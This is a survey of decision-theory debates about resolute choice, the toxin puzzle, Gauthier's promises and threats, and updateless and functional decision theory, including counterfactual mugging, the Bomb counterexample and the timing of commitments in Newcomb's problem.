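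McClennen also conceded that foresight is enough to protect people with cyclical preferences from the money pump, which in his view exploits only myopic choosers. Rabinowicz agreed until 1997, when he found that a modified pump could exploit a sophisticated chooser too. If he is right, resolve may be worth more to people with cyclical preferences than McClennen claimed.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, devised a case to isolate the question of whether having a plan can give you a reason to carry it out. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change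 your mind.

You would gladly be ill for a day for $1 million. By tomorrow afternoon, however, you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you expect to change your mind for this reason, you don't now intend to drink it. Your son suggests pledging everything you own to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink, or hiring a hitman, but the contract forbids external incentives and hypnosis. In Kavka's story you also look for evidence, as in Newcomb's problem, that people who received the offer in the past won if and only if they drank. A private investigator finds either that you are the first to receive the offer or that past winners drank less often than past losers.

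Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, so we cannot form them at will. In his toxin puzzle, the million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide but not universal agreement that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention simply by deciding to.

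The toxin puzzle is a hard test for resolute choice because nothing except the plan favours drinking. Parfit's hitchhiker also has gratitude as a reason to pay the driver who saved him, and the woman at the desk might win $5 million. If a plan can make drinking rational, it can do so without gratitude, reputation or a further prize.

### Gauthier on promises

David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that it is rational to drink the toxin. He begins with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both do better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help only if she expects help in return. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so he will lose nothing by breaking his word. He is also a poor liar, and his neighbour can judge sincerity well.

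Gauthier puts numbers on a variant of the story. For the farmer, harvesting together is worth 8, harvesting alone 5, and accepting help without returning it 10. If he thinks the difference between 10 and 8 will be reason enough not to return the help, he cannot sincerely promise to return it, and he gets 5. Gauthier says the farmer should instead ask whether he is better off keeping the promise than he would have been without it. He is, since 8 is more than 5, so he should help. A farmer who reasons this way can make the promise sincerely, and gets 8.

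Gauthier compares keeping a promise with having made no promise, not with having made the best promise available. Suppose someone offers $100 for an object that he should have known he could get for $50. If the object is worth $100 to him, he should still pay, because sellers would not deal with a buyer who defaulted whenever he decided he had offered too much. But suppose a man promises to meet a friend "come what may", and then remembers that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier thinks he may break his word, because he would have done better to promise nothing.

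Drinking the toxin passes the same test, since $1 million and a day's illness are better than no money. To persuade doubters, Gauthier imagines that the billionaire would also pay you if you bound yourself to drink. You could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. That would be worth it for $1 million, and deciding to drink would get you the same money without the miserable night.

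### Gauthier on threats

In the 1980s, Gauthier held that if it was rational to adopt an intention, it was rational to act on it, provided the agent had good reasons at the time and circumstances were as expected. He used this to defend deterrence. By 1994 he thought the defence was mistaken, and he illustrated the problem with a second story.

A farmer shares the upkeep of a lane with his neighbour, who is thinking of leaving all the work to him. He threatens to let the lane go to ruin if she stops helping. Gauthier only ranks the outcomes, but suppose shared upkeep is worth 10 to the farmer, doing all the work himself is worth 6, and a ruined lane is worth 0. If the threat has a 90 percent chance of working, making it has an expected value of 9, compared with 6 for saying nothing. On Gauthier's earlier view, the farmer should make the threat and carry it out if it fails.

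The later test gives a different answer. Once the threat has failed, carrying it out leaves the farmer with 0, whereas he would have had 6 if he had never made it, so he should maintain the lane. Because he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make the threat. According to Gauthier, the farmer learns from the failure that making the threat was not to his advantage. A farmer whose neighbour has come to help with the harvest learns no such thing about his promise, because it has had exactly the effect he wanted.

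The new test has a drawback, which Gauthier shows by adding a risk to the harvest story. There is now a 20 percent chance that helping in return will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8. Promising to help is still better in advance, with an expected payoff of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 against 5 without the promise. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so he would break it. The neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she never helps him. Since he will keep the promise only if he is lucky, her expected payoff from helping is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is less than 9. She therefore refuses, and he gets 5.

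Gauthier recovers some of this loss by letting agents adopt policies that cover many cases. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, but retaliating is rational if the firm is still better off than it would have been with no such policy. This reasoning doesn't extend to what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out a single threat would lose more than the whole policy could gain. He admits that a rational agent must therefore sometimes forgo a threat that would have been worth making.

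Gauthier's later view is thus weaker than McClennen's. The woman at the desk would rather have the million than gamble, so she would not say she is better off gambling than if she had never planned to. Under Gauthier's test, she should take the million, even though gambling was the better plan.

MacIntosh (2022) doubts that there is a stable position here. He argues that both of Gauthier's theories give the same verdicts as the orthodox theory, and so license neither promises nor threats. He says the only consistent theory that would satisfy Gauthier's own standard would license both, but only by letting agents first revise their aims so that carrying out their intentions would serve those aims.

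### Reasons to intend and reasons to act

Many critics accept that being disposed to drink the toxin is beneficial, but deny that this makes drinking it rational. Parfit (2001) holds that it can be rational to give ourselves a disposition that is in our interests, but irrational to act on it. He also objects that Gauthier's argument for being trustworthy seems equally to show that we should be disposed to carry out our own threats and ignore other people's. The 1994 test answers part of the objection about threats, but not the first objection.

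Beliefs illustrate the critics' point. A false belief might improve someone's life, and she might have good reason to bring herself to hold it, but it would still be false. Gauthier replies that actions have no separate standard that corresponds to truth. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting the promises it enables one to make, and an act is rational if such deliberation supports it. He thinks it would be odd to accept a theory of rationality that an agent must get around to achieve its aims.

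Gauthier's reply shows that his theory is coherent, but not that the critics' theory is wrong, and he himself finds no formal inconsistency in theirs. The critics can say that single acts can be judged by how well things go from then on. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier and McClennen for how they connect rationally forming an intention with rationally carrying it out.

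### Bratman on regret

Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives intentions a more modest role. He argues that people have limited time to think and a great need to coordinate, so they benefit from habits of not reconsidering what they have settled. He limits this defence because he wants to avoid "rule-worship", which is sticking to a rule when breaking it would plainly be better.

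In *Strength of Will*, a set of lecture notes, Holton (2009) explains how Bratman deals with the toxin puzzle. Bratman accepts a "linking principle" that an agent should not form an intention it expects it should rationally abandon when the time comes. Resolute choice is compatible with this principle, because a resolute agent ranks its options as it did when it made the plan. The objection is that resolute choice leaves the agent too little to decide at the time of action, as if it were a machine locked into the plan. Bratman adds the condition that, at the end of the plan, the agent must be glad if it kept to the plan and sorry if it did not.

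The condition distinguishes cases of temptation from the toxin puzzle. Someone who resolves to save her money until Tuesday may want to spend it on Monday, but she has a reason to wait if she would later regret spending it. Someone who already has the million will not regret having skipped the toxin. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, agrees that looking back in this way provides the basis for a compelling solution to the puzzle. The condition is less helpful for the woman at the desk, who will probably be glad if she gambles and wins, and very sorry if she loses.

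Holton argues that the condition also excludes some sensible resolutions. In his example, Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and vows undying commitment to whichever he is with. It would clearly be rational for him to choose one and stay with her. But if he is naturally contented, he won't regret failing, and if he is naturally discontented, he will be unhappy whether he succeeds or fails.

### Holton on leaving a question closed

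In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton defends resolve in another way. He treats a resolution as an intention meant partly to defeat contrary inclinations the agent expects to have. Weakness of will, on his view, is unreasonably giving up a resolution because of those inclinations. Keeping a resolution can also be unreasonable, as when someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and refuses to drink when the thirst becomes terrible.

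Holton says that a person is irrational if she reconsiders a resolution, concludes that she should change course, and then keeps to the resolution anyway. But she need not be irrational if she never reconsiders it, even if she would have changed her mind had she done so. He gives the example of an officer defending a ship against an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. With more calculation, the officer could find the attacker's exact position and fire a single missile. Because he expects further attacks, he instead decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes, and turns to other things. He might well choose the single missile if he reconsidered, but it was reasonable to form the intention and not reconsider it.

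We may be unable to form the intention to drink the toxin, but Holton denies that this makes the intention irrational. He suggests thinking about how we would bring up children in a world full of such offers. We already teach them not to reconsider what to do once they have made a promise.

The usual criticism is that a resolution may be no stronger than the judgment it is meant to protect. Holton treats a resolution as an intention to act together with an intention not to reconsider, and *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) extends the objection to accounts that replace the second intention with a desire. The toxin case raises a further difficulty. The officer expects to be too busy to reconsider, and the dieter expects her judgment to be worse when the cake arrives, but the billionaire's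 guest will have time tomorrow, a clear head, and the same information about the toxin that he had at midnight. The million dollars he gets for forming the intention seems to be the only thing that could justify not reconsidering it, and the original dispute was about whether that is the right kind of reason.

Holton also asks whether his account applies to Newcomb's problem, where an agent has usually made no commitment before it reaches the boxes. His distinction suggests that people who had committed themselves to a policy of taking one box need not be irrational if they failed to reconsider it when the time came. But it gives an agent who first hears of the problem when the boxes are already in front of it no reason to take one box, because that agent has no earlier resolution to keep.

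## The view that the policy is the thing to be chosen

An agent that first hears of Newcomb's problem when it is already in front of the boxes has made no resolution, but some theorists think it should take one box anyway. They say it should work out which policy would have been best to adopt before it had any information, and then follow that policy now. Three theories of this kind appeared between 2009 and 2017, two of them from contributors to LessWrong, an online forum.

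### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where following the best policy brings the agent no benefit. Omega, a predictor that never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again.

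| | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Result on heads | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Result on tails | −$100 | $0 |
| Value before the toss | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 | $0 |
| Value after tails | −$100 | $0 |

Followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay when Omega asks. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that they would nevertheless have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. Someone who takes one box in the transparent Newcomb problem gets a million dollars, whereas someone who pays Omega loses $100 and knows that nothing will make up for it.

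Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Before the toss, the policy of paying is better as long as it makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment, since 1 percent of $10,000 is $100.

In a symmetric version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses gets nothing, so the objection that the payer gives up real money for a gain in a branch that never happened does not apply. Once the coin has landed, though, refusing still saves $100, because Omega's reward depends only on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

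### What each theory maximises

Meacham's cohesive decision theory ranks comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The value of a strategy CS is

Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial probability for w on the supposition that it follows CS, and iu(w) is its initial utility for w. The agent performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for its present problem. In Nesov's case, the initial probability of heads is one half, so the agent pays. What it has learned still matters, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of knowledge.

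Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the agent as a program, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and observations and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent considers what would follow logically if S returned Y on input X. Everything that runs S would receive Y, and so would anything that runs a different program with the same outputs. The agent returns the Y that maximises

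Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where E is a possible history of the worlds the agent cares about, P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if S returns Y, and U(E) is its utility.

The agent never sets a world's probability to zero because of an observation. It may ignore worlds where S never receives X only if nothing in them depends on what S would return. In Nesov's case, the heads world contains Omega's prediction of S, so it stays in the sum. Dai writes the case as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. The average final balance is $5,050 if S pays and $100 if it refuses.

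This procedure, which later writers call updateless decision theory, still takes evidence into account. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answer. The best policy is always to state the share of red balls among those that remain, so after one red ball the agent says 4/9. An agent that updated its beliefs after each draw would give the same answers. As with the farmer and her weather report, planning and updating agree because the draws do not depend on the agent's policy.

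Dai's original formula picks an output for one input at a time, which can leave copies of an agent unable to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the labels 1 and 2, and both win if they press different buttons. Neither button is better for copy 1 until it knows what copy 2 will do. A later version of the theory solves this by choosing the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. As McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, presents it, the agent computes

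EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for every mapping f, where M(f, E) is the weight of history E if the agent implements f. It finds the best mapping without looking at its input, and then applies that mapping to whatever input it has received.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from CDT. In their notation, CDT selects the act a that maximises

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).

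Here V is the utility of the outcome and x is what the agent has observed. The operator "do" sets the act to a, recalculates whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else as it was. Functional decision theory (FDT) maximises instead

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The agent now supposes that its decision function outputs a when given the agent's probabilities P, a graph G of what depends on what, and the observation x. If a predictor made its forecast by computing the same function, changing the supposed output also changes the supposed forecast.

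FDT also uses the observation x differently from CDT. A CDT agent treats x as settled, so in Nesov's case it is certain that the coin landed tails. In FDT, x only specifies which output of the function the agent is evaluating, and heads still has a probability of one half. The agent compares an expected gain of $4,950 from paying with nothing from refusing, and pays. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the formula to single acts but say they prefer a version that selects whole policies, which gives different results only in some problems with several agents.

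### What depends on the policy

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between an agent and its predictor subjunctive dependence. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum, although neither affects the other. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and we would learn nothing about the other's color by painting one green. When an agent using functional decision theory imagines acting differently, it keeps the links that come from a shared computation and drops the coincidental ones.

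The theories diverge here. Meacham's formula has an evidential and a causal version, which differ in how the agent supposes that it follows a strategy. The table applies each theory to a Newcomb's problem in which the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, and to the case of a gene that causes both smoking and cancer.

| Theory | What varies with the policy | Early forecast | Smoking |
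|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive, evidential | Whatever is correlated with the strategy | One box | Abstain, if a strategy of smoking is evidence of the gene |
| Cohesive, causal | Whatever following the strategy would cause | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Updateless | Whatever follows logically from the program's output | One box | Smoke |
| Functional | Whatever depends on the decision function | One box | Smoke |

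Sometimes evaluating policies matters more than which links between choices and outcomes the agent takes into account. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter in only two cases: if there are no termites and she will respond by paying $1,000, or if there are termites and she will not pay. After she gets the letter, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But if the rumour has a 50% chance of being true, a policy of paying has an expected cost of $500,500, while a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $500,000. Her policy affects when she gets letters, but not whether she has termites. FDT recommends refusing, and so does the evidential version of Meacham's theory, because her initial probability of termites is the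 same under either policy.

The updateless and functional formulas don't specify how to work out what would follow if a decision function gave a different output. The function's output is fixed, so supposing it were different is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Dai leaves this task to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph G as given, and say that finding a way to construct it is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. If the predictor has an exact copy of the agent, the prediction would obviously change with the agent's output, but it is much less clear how much the forecast of a driver who reads faces would change if the hitchhiker's decision function had a different output.

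### Acting as if one had committed

Nesov notes that an agent who knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay. His agent can't do this, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Followers of the three theories don't need the contract. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent acts as it would have precommitted to act. It doesn't have to foresee the problem or spend resources on binding itself.

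An FDT agent also has no reason to avoid information. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a follower of EDT has a reason not to look into the boxes, but an FDT agent takes one box whether or not it looks, so looking does it no harm.

Resolute choice doesn't help Nesov's agent, which never adopted a plan. Meacham points out that his own theory, unlike those of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. The agent only has to work out what it would have bound itself to do, and it can work this out for the first time when Omega asks for the money.

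An actual plan can still make a difference when no policy is best, as when Satan offers Eve the apple. Meacham says that his theory permits Eve to stop at some point, while the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen require her to stop if she has planned to.

### Why the best policy is never worse in advance

Adherents can prove that no other way of choosing does better ex ante. Let π* be the policy with the highest ex ante value V(π). An agent that follows some other rule, such as taking the best act at each point, still does something in each situation, and these acts make up a policy π′. Since π* has the highest value, V(π*) ≥ V(π′). For the farmer the two values are equal, and in Nesov's case they differ by $4,950.

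The proof assumes that payoffs depend only on the policy, not on how the agent arrived at it, and that the agent will carry out the policy. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so his theory tells her to go even though she expects to drink, whereas a sophisticated chooser would stay at home. He lists this recommendation among the theory's counterintuitive results.

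The proof also uses a single prior, meaning a probability distribution from before the evidence came in, to find the best policy and to judge the result, but it doesn't specify which prior to use. A comment on Nesov's post introduces No-mega, who never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the agent initially has probability p of meeting No-mega and otherwise meets Omega, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent facing Omega must therefore consider how likely it once was to meet No-mega, even though it now knows that it hasn't.

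The coin raises the same problem. Nesov stipulates that it is deterministic, so a prior that included enough physics would have given tails a probability of 1, and an agent with that prior would refuse. The agent pays only if its prior leaves out the facts that settled the toss. It is hard to say how much the prior should leave out. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first beliefs the agent ever had, and prefers the probabilities it ought to have with no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether there is exactly one such distribution or whether different agents can have different ones. If they can, two agents with the same evidence and desires may rationally give Omega different answers.

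Several people have asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable according to its initial beliefs when it now has better ones. He replies that if by "reasonable" they mean what standard decision theory prescribes, they are assuming that his theory is false. He is right that the complaint doesn't refute his theory, but the proof doesn't answer the complaint, since everyone already agrees that paying looked better before the toss.

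### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised the best-known counterexample to FDT in 2019. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left only if she forecast that the agent would take Right, and her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she forecast Right. FDT recommends taking Left. MacAskill considers this plainly wrong, since the agent can see the bomb and could save its life for $100.

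The ex ante calculation does favour Left. Suppose the agent counts its death as a loss of $10 million. If its policy is to take Left even on seeing a bomb, it dies only when the predictor errs, so the expected loss is far less than a cent. With a policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb, it will almost certainly find one and pay $100. Left is the better policy only because the error rate is tiny. At one error in 10,000, the expected loss from a policy of taking Left would be $1,000, and FDT would recommend Right.

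Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted this kind of result in a case of their own. A blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to reveal something that would cost the victim $1,000,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay, but she has a 0.09 percent chance of wrongly predicting that someone who would refuse will pay. A policy of refusing therefore has an expected cost of $900, compared with $1,000 for a policy of paying. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat, when it knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1 percent, it would pay.

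Defenders of FDT can say that agents who would take Left almost never see a bomb. An agent who did see one would also have far more reason to doubt the note than to believe that such a predictor had erred. If the predictor worked by simulating people, the agent might even wonder whether it was the simulation. These replies explain why the case is hard to imagine, but FDT still recommends Left. MacAskill stipulates that the bomb is real, and a theory that covers every possible observation must recommend an action for this one.

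The argument has continued on LessWrong, including in an August 2025 post titled *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. In Bomb, though, both sides can agree on the payoffs, the error rate and the presence of the bomb, and still disagree about whether an agent that can see the bomb should give any weight to the far more likely outcomes in which there was no bomb.

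### Arguments from success

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Greene calls theories with this motivation "success-first" and gives them a more careful defence. He thinks that results should come before axioms, and compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist, who finds out what a drug does by testing it. In an example he takes from Schelling, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. According to Greene, the standard game-theoretic answer is to pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better, and for Schelling this is enough to make the rule of saying "heads" rational.

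One obstacle is that rational choice depends on what an agent believes, while success depends on what is true. Greene's solution is to describe the agent's beliefs in full, imagine a situation in which they are accurate, and work out how agents would do on average. For Nesov's coin, this means imagining many agents who face a fair toss and an accurate Omega. On average, agents gain $4,950 if their theory requires them to pay and nothing if it doesn't. Comparing acts gives the opposite result, as in Newcomb's problem, because agents who saw tails lose $100 by paying. So the method supports FDT only if one first agrees to test theories instead of acts.

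Success arguments also need a limit on which problems count, because someone could always reward agents for following a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares count only "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. This excludes Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz's case in which a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem where FDT does worse than a rival, but they admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally. For example, if someone punishes every agent that does what a copy of a particular FDT agent would do, the outcome depends only on behaviour, but that agent always loses and others may not.

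Bomb is fair by their informal test, and agents who would take Left do better on average. So it challenges the idea that average success shows which act is rational, rather than the claim that FDT succeeds.

### Dispositions and acts

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz traces the disagreement to what each side evaluates. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent to have it, whereas standard theories judge the choice the agent now faces. CDT's supporters can agree that it is better to be someone who pays Omega and still say that paying is a mistake. On this view, FDT is a good answer to the question of which disposition to have, but its supporters mistake it for an answer to what to do.

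Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two questions cannot have different answers. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They add that supporters of every theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. Parfit's answer to Gauthier, that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it, applies to both points.

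They also argue from a single act, without relying on dispositions. In their version of the Damascus story, someone offers to sell the man, for $1, a coin that Death cannot predict, which would give him an even chance of survival. A follower of CDT treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so one city or the other always seems to offer at least an even chance already. He turns down the coin, although he fully expects to die without it. This is a serious objection to CDT, but it doesn't particularly support choosing policies, because a follower of EDT would buy the coin too.

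*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers another defence, one compatible with much of Schwarz's diagnosis. It proposes that the reason to pay Omega comes from outside decision theory, from something like cooperating with one's past self. The recommendations stay the same but become easier to accept, since people already think they can have reason to keep an agreement that no longer benefits them. This account fits Nesov's agent, who would have welcomed the deal before the toss, but it fits less well when the prediction was made before the agent was born, because no earlier self could have gained from the arrangement.

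## Whether a commitment must come before the predictor looks

Supporters of all three views can agree that an agent who knows it will face Newcomb's problem gains by committing to take one box, if it can do so before the predictor has learned anything about it. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial, even though he thinks nobody can rationally decide to take one box. The disagreement begins once the predictor has learned what it needs.

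### Three moments

This question requires distinguishing when the agent commits, when the predictor gathers its information, and when the agent acts. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a facility where a participant first spends a short time in an examination room. There the predictor may measure anything from his height to details of his brain. After he leaves, the predictor makes its forecast and fills the boxes. He then enters a second room, where he has ample time to think before he chooses. He could commit on the way to the facility or in the corridor between the rooms.

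| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | Agent commits | Predictor examines the agent | Predictor fills the boxes | Agent acts |
| Late commitment | Predictor examines the agent | Agent commits | Predictor fills the boxes | Agent acts |

In the second row, the agent commits before the predictor fills the boxes but still too late, because the predictor will fill them using notes it has already taken.

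A commitment can change the prediction only if it affects the information the predictor uses. It must therefore come before the predictor looks, but that is not enough. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives the example of a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. No commitment the agent makes in its lifetime can affect that evidence, including one made before the predictor examines it, so CDT recommends taking both boxes even if the agent chooses its policy in childhood.

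If the predictor will examine her closely, a follower of CDT should pay beforehand to bind herself to taking one box, as with the $300,000 contract. After the examination, binding herself would cost her $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds, so if she is still free she should take both boxes. The two pieces of advice are consistent because binding affects the contents of the box only if she does it before the examination.

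### Burgess's two stages

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, because in both an agent can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. He divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, separated by the moment when the predictor has all the information it will use. In the first stage the agent can still influence what goes into the opaque box, and should commit to taking that box alone. In the second stage the agent should take both boxes. Burgess thinks the advice for the second stage hardly matters in practice, because the first stage determines what happens to nearly all the money. People who reach the second stage without a commitment will almost certainly miss the million, and he thinks they have only themselves to blame.

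Burgess treats the forecast and the choice as effects of a common cause, which might be the agent's brain state shortly before the first stage ends. He does not advise agents to trick the predictor by seeming committed during the examination and switching afterwards, and he does not assume that the predictor cannot foresee what the agent will think in the second stage.

His comparison with the toxin puzzle also shows why the first piece of advice is hard to follow. An agent that expects to take both boxes in the second stage has not committed in the first. To commit, it needs either a binding device or resolve of the kind McClennen defended. In one respect Newcomb's problem is stricter than Kavka's. Kavka's guest can sincerely intend to drink the toxin, change his mind at breakfast and still keep the million. Newcomb's predictor forecasts the act rather than the intention, so if it foresees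 a change of mind, it leaves the opaque box empty even if the agent's intention was sincere.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

A computer program can commit itself by changing its own code, and the same timing rule applies. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with two identical programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a programmer can alter one program after the code is copied, she should make it defect, because this gains a point whatever the other does. If she writes the code before it is copied, she should make it cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. A programmer using CDT would make both choices, since writing the original code causally affects what both programs do.

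A CDT agent that can edit itself will reason like the programmer. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the agent that results. Suppose the CDT agent rewrites itself at noon on Monday. One predictor scanned it that morning, another scans it on Tuesday, and both present their boxes on Friday. The new agent takes one box from the Tuesday predictor and both boxes from the Monday predictor. For as long as it runs, it will treat predictors differently depending on whether they scanned it before or after noon on that Monday.

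According to CDT, a rule that always takes one box gives up $1,000 in each game where the predictor looked before the agent wrote the rule, and causes no gain in return. The agent therefore has a motive to write an exception for those games, even if a rule without one may seem simpler, unless the extra code costs more than it saves.

Critics of CDT regard the exception as a defect. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has the source code of a wealthy trading program and can deploy a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher deploys the virus only when quite sure that the program will pay. The program is safe if it rewrites itself to refuse such demands before the researcher gets the code. Once the researcher has the code, a program that follows CDT has no reason to make this change, because it assumes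 that rewriting itself cannot affect a forecast made from the old version. The researcher can foresee that too. A supporter of CDT can reply that the program is right about what it can still affect. This repeats the original dispute about Newcomb's problem, with a choice of program in place of a choice of boxes.

### Predictors and lesions

In the smoking-gene problem, people who abstain are less likely to carry the gene, but no commitment comes early enough to change a person's genes. Even a woman who resolves at age ten never to smoke has the same genes as before. She can, however, influence a predictor's forecast by committing before it examines her. Functional decision theory also distinguishes the two cases, but by whether the forecast depends on the agent's decision function, regardless of the order of events.

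Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, shows the contrast with causal diagrams that include the agent's decision theory as a variable. In his diagram for smoking, where the gene is a genetic lesion, the theory influences whether the agent smokes, but no arrow runs from the theory to the lesion. In his diagram for Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the theory to the prediction. The predictor may use traits such as age, sex and education, which can influence the theory a person holds. It may also use eye movements, body language and neural activity, which the theory might influence.

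Sjölander then takes the position of a policy-maker who can promote one decision theory throughout a population, for example through education, and wants people to end up with as much money as possible. Let x be the sum in the transparent box and z the sum that may be in the opaque box. Let p(CDT) be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if people follow CDT, and p(EDT) the same probability if they follow EDT. Followers of CDT take both boxes and, provided the predictor is accurate enough, followers of EDT take one. Their average winnings are

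CDT: x + z × (1 − p(CDT))

EDT: z × (1 − p(EDT)).

CDT does better if Δ, defined as p(CDT) − p(EDT), is less than x/z. With the usual sums, x/z is 0.001, so promoting EDT is worthwhile if switching people from CDT to EDT raises the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Δ differs from the predictor's observed success. Sjölander shows that followers of EDT take one box if the predictor forecasts two-boxing more often for two-boxers than for one-boxers and the difference in frequency exceeds x/z, the same threshold as for Δ. Suppose a predictor uses only age, and forecasts two-boxing for 70 percent of two-boxers and 30 percent of one-boxers. The observed difference is 0.4, so followers of EDT take one box. But learning a new theory doesn't change anyone's age, so Δ is zero, and a campaign for EDT would cost each person it converted $1,000.

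The timing of the campaign matters for the same reason. A course in decision theory that ends before the predictor examines the students can make Δ large if the predictor reads brains. If the course is given after the examination, Δ is zero, however accurate the predictor was about people who never took the course.

The calculation assumes that the predictor treats any two theories alike if they recommend the same act, so followers of one are no harder to predict than followers of the other. It also ranks theories by what happens when somebody instils them, as in the second of Greene's two experiments, so someone who favours taking both boxes can accept the whole model.

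### Whether the decision was there all along

Some philosophers deny that a person already in front of the boxes is too late to commit. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) considers an agent that meets the transparent version of Newcomb's problem without having made any commitment. The agent realises it would have liked to commit to taking only one box if it saw the million, and decides to act as though it had. There is a 99 percent chance that the predictor foresaw this, in which case the agent leaves with the million.

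LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Pre-Commitment* calls this agent's position effective pre-commitment, which requires no step. Formal pre-commitment is a visible step, such as a public announcement, a deposit or a change to one's source code. In a deterministic world the agent's state already fixes what it will do, so anyone who knew that state and the surroundings in enough detail could predict the act. On this view the two kinds differ only in that a formal commitment is easier to predict. Either kind gets the agent the million if the predictor can read it, and binds the agent if it in fact follows through.

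Effective pre-commitment helps explain how a predictor could be right about people who have never heard of the problem. But it is not something an agent does, and people who will take both boxes have it as much as people who will take one.

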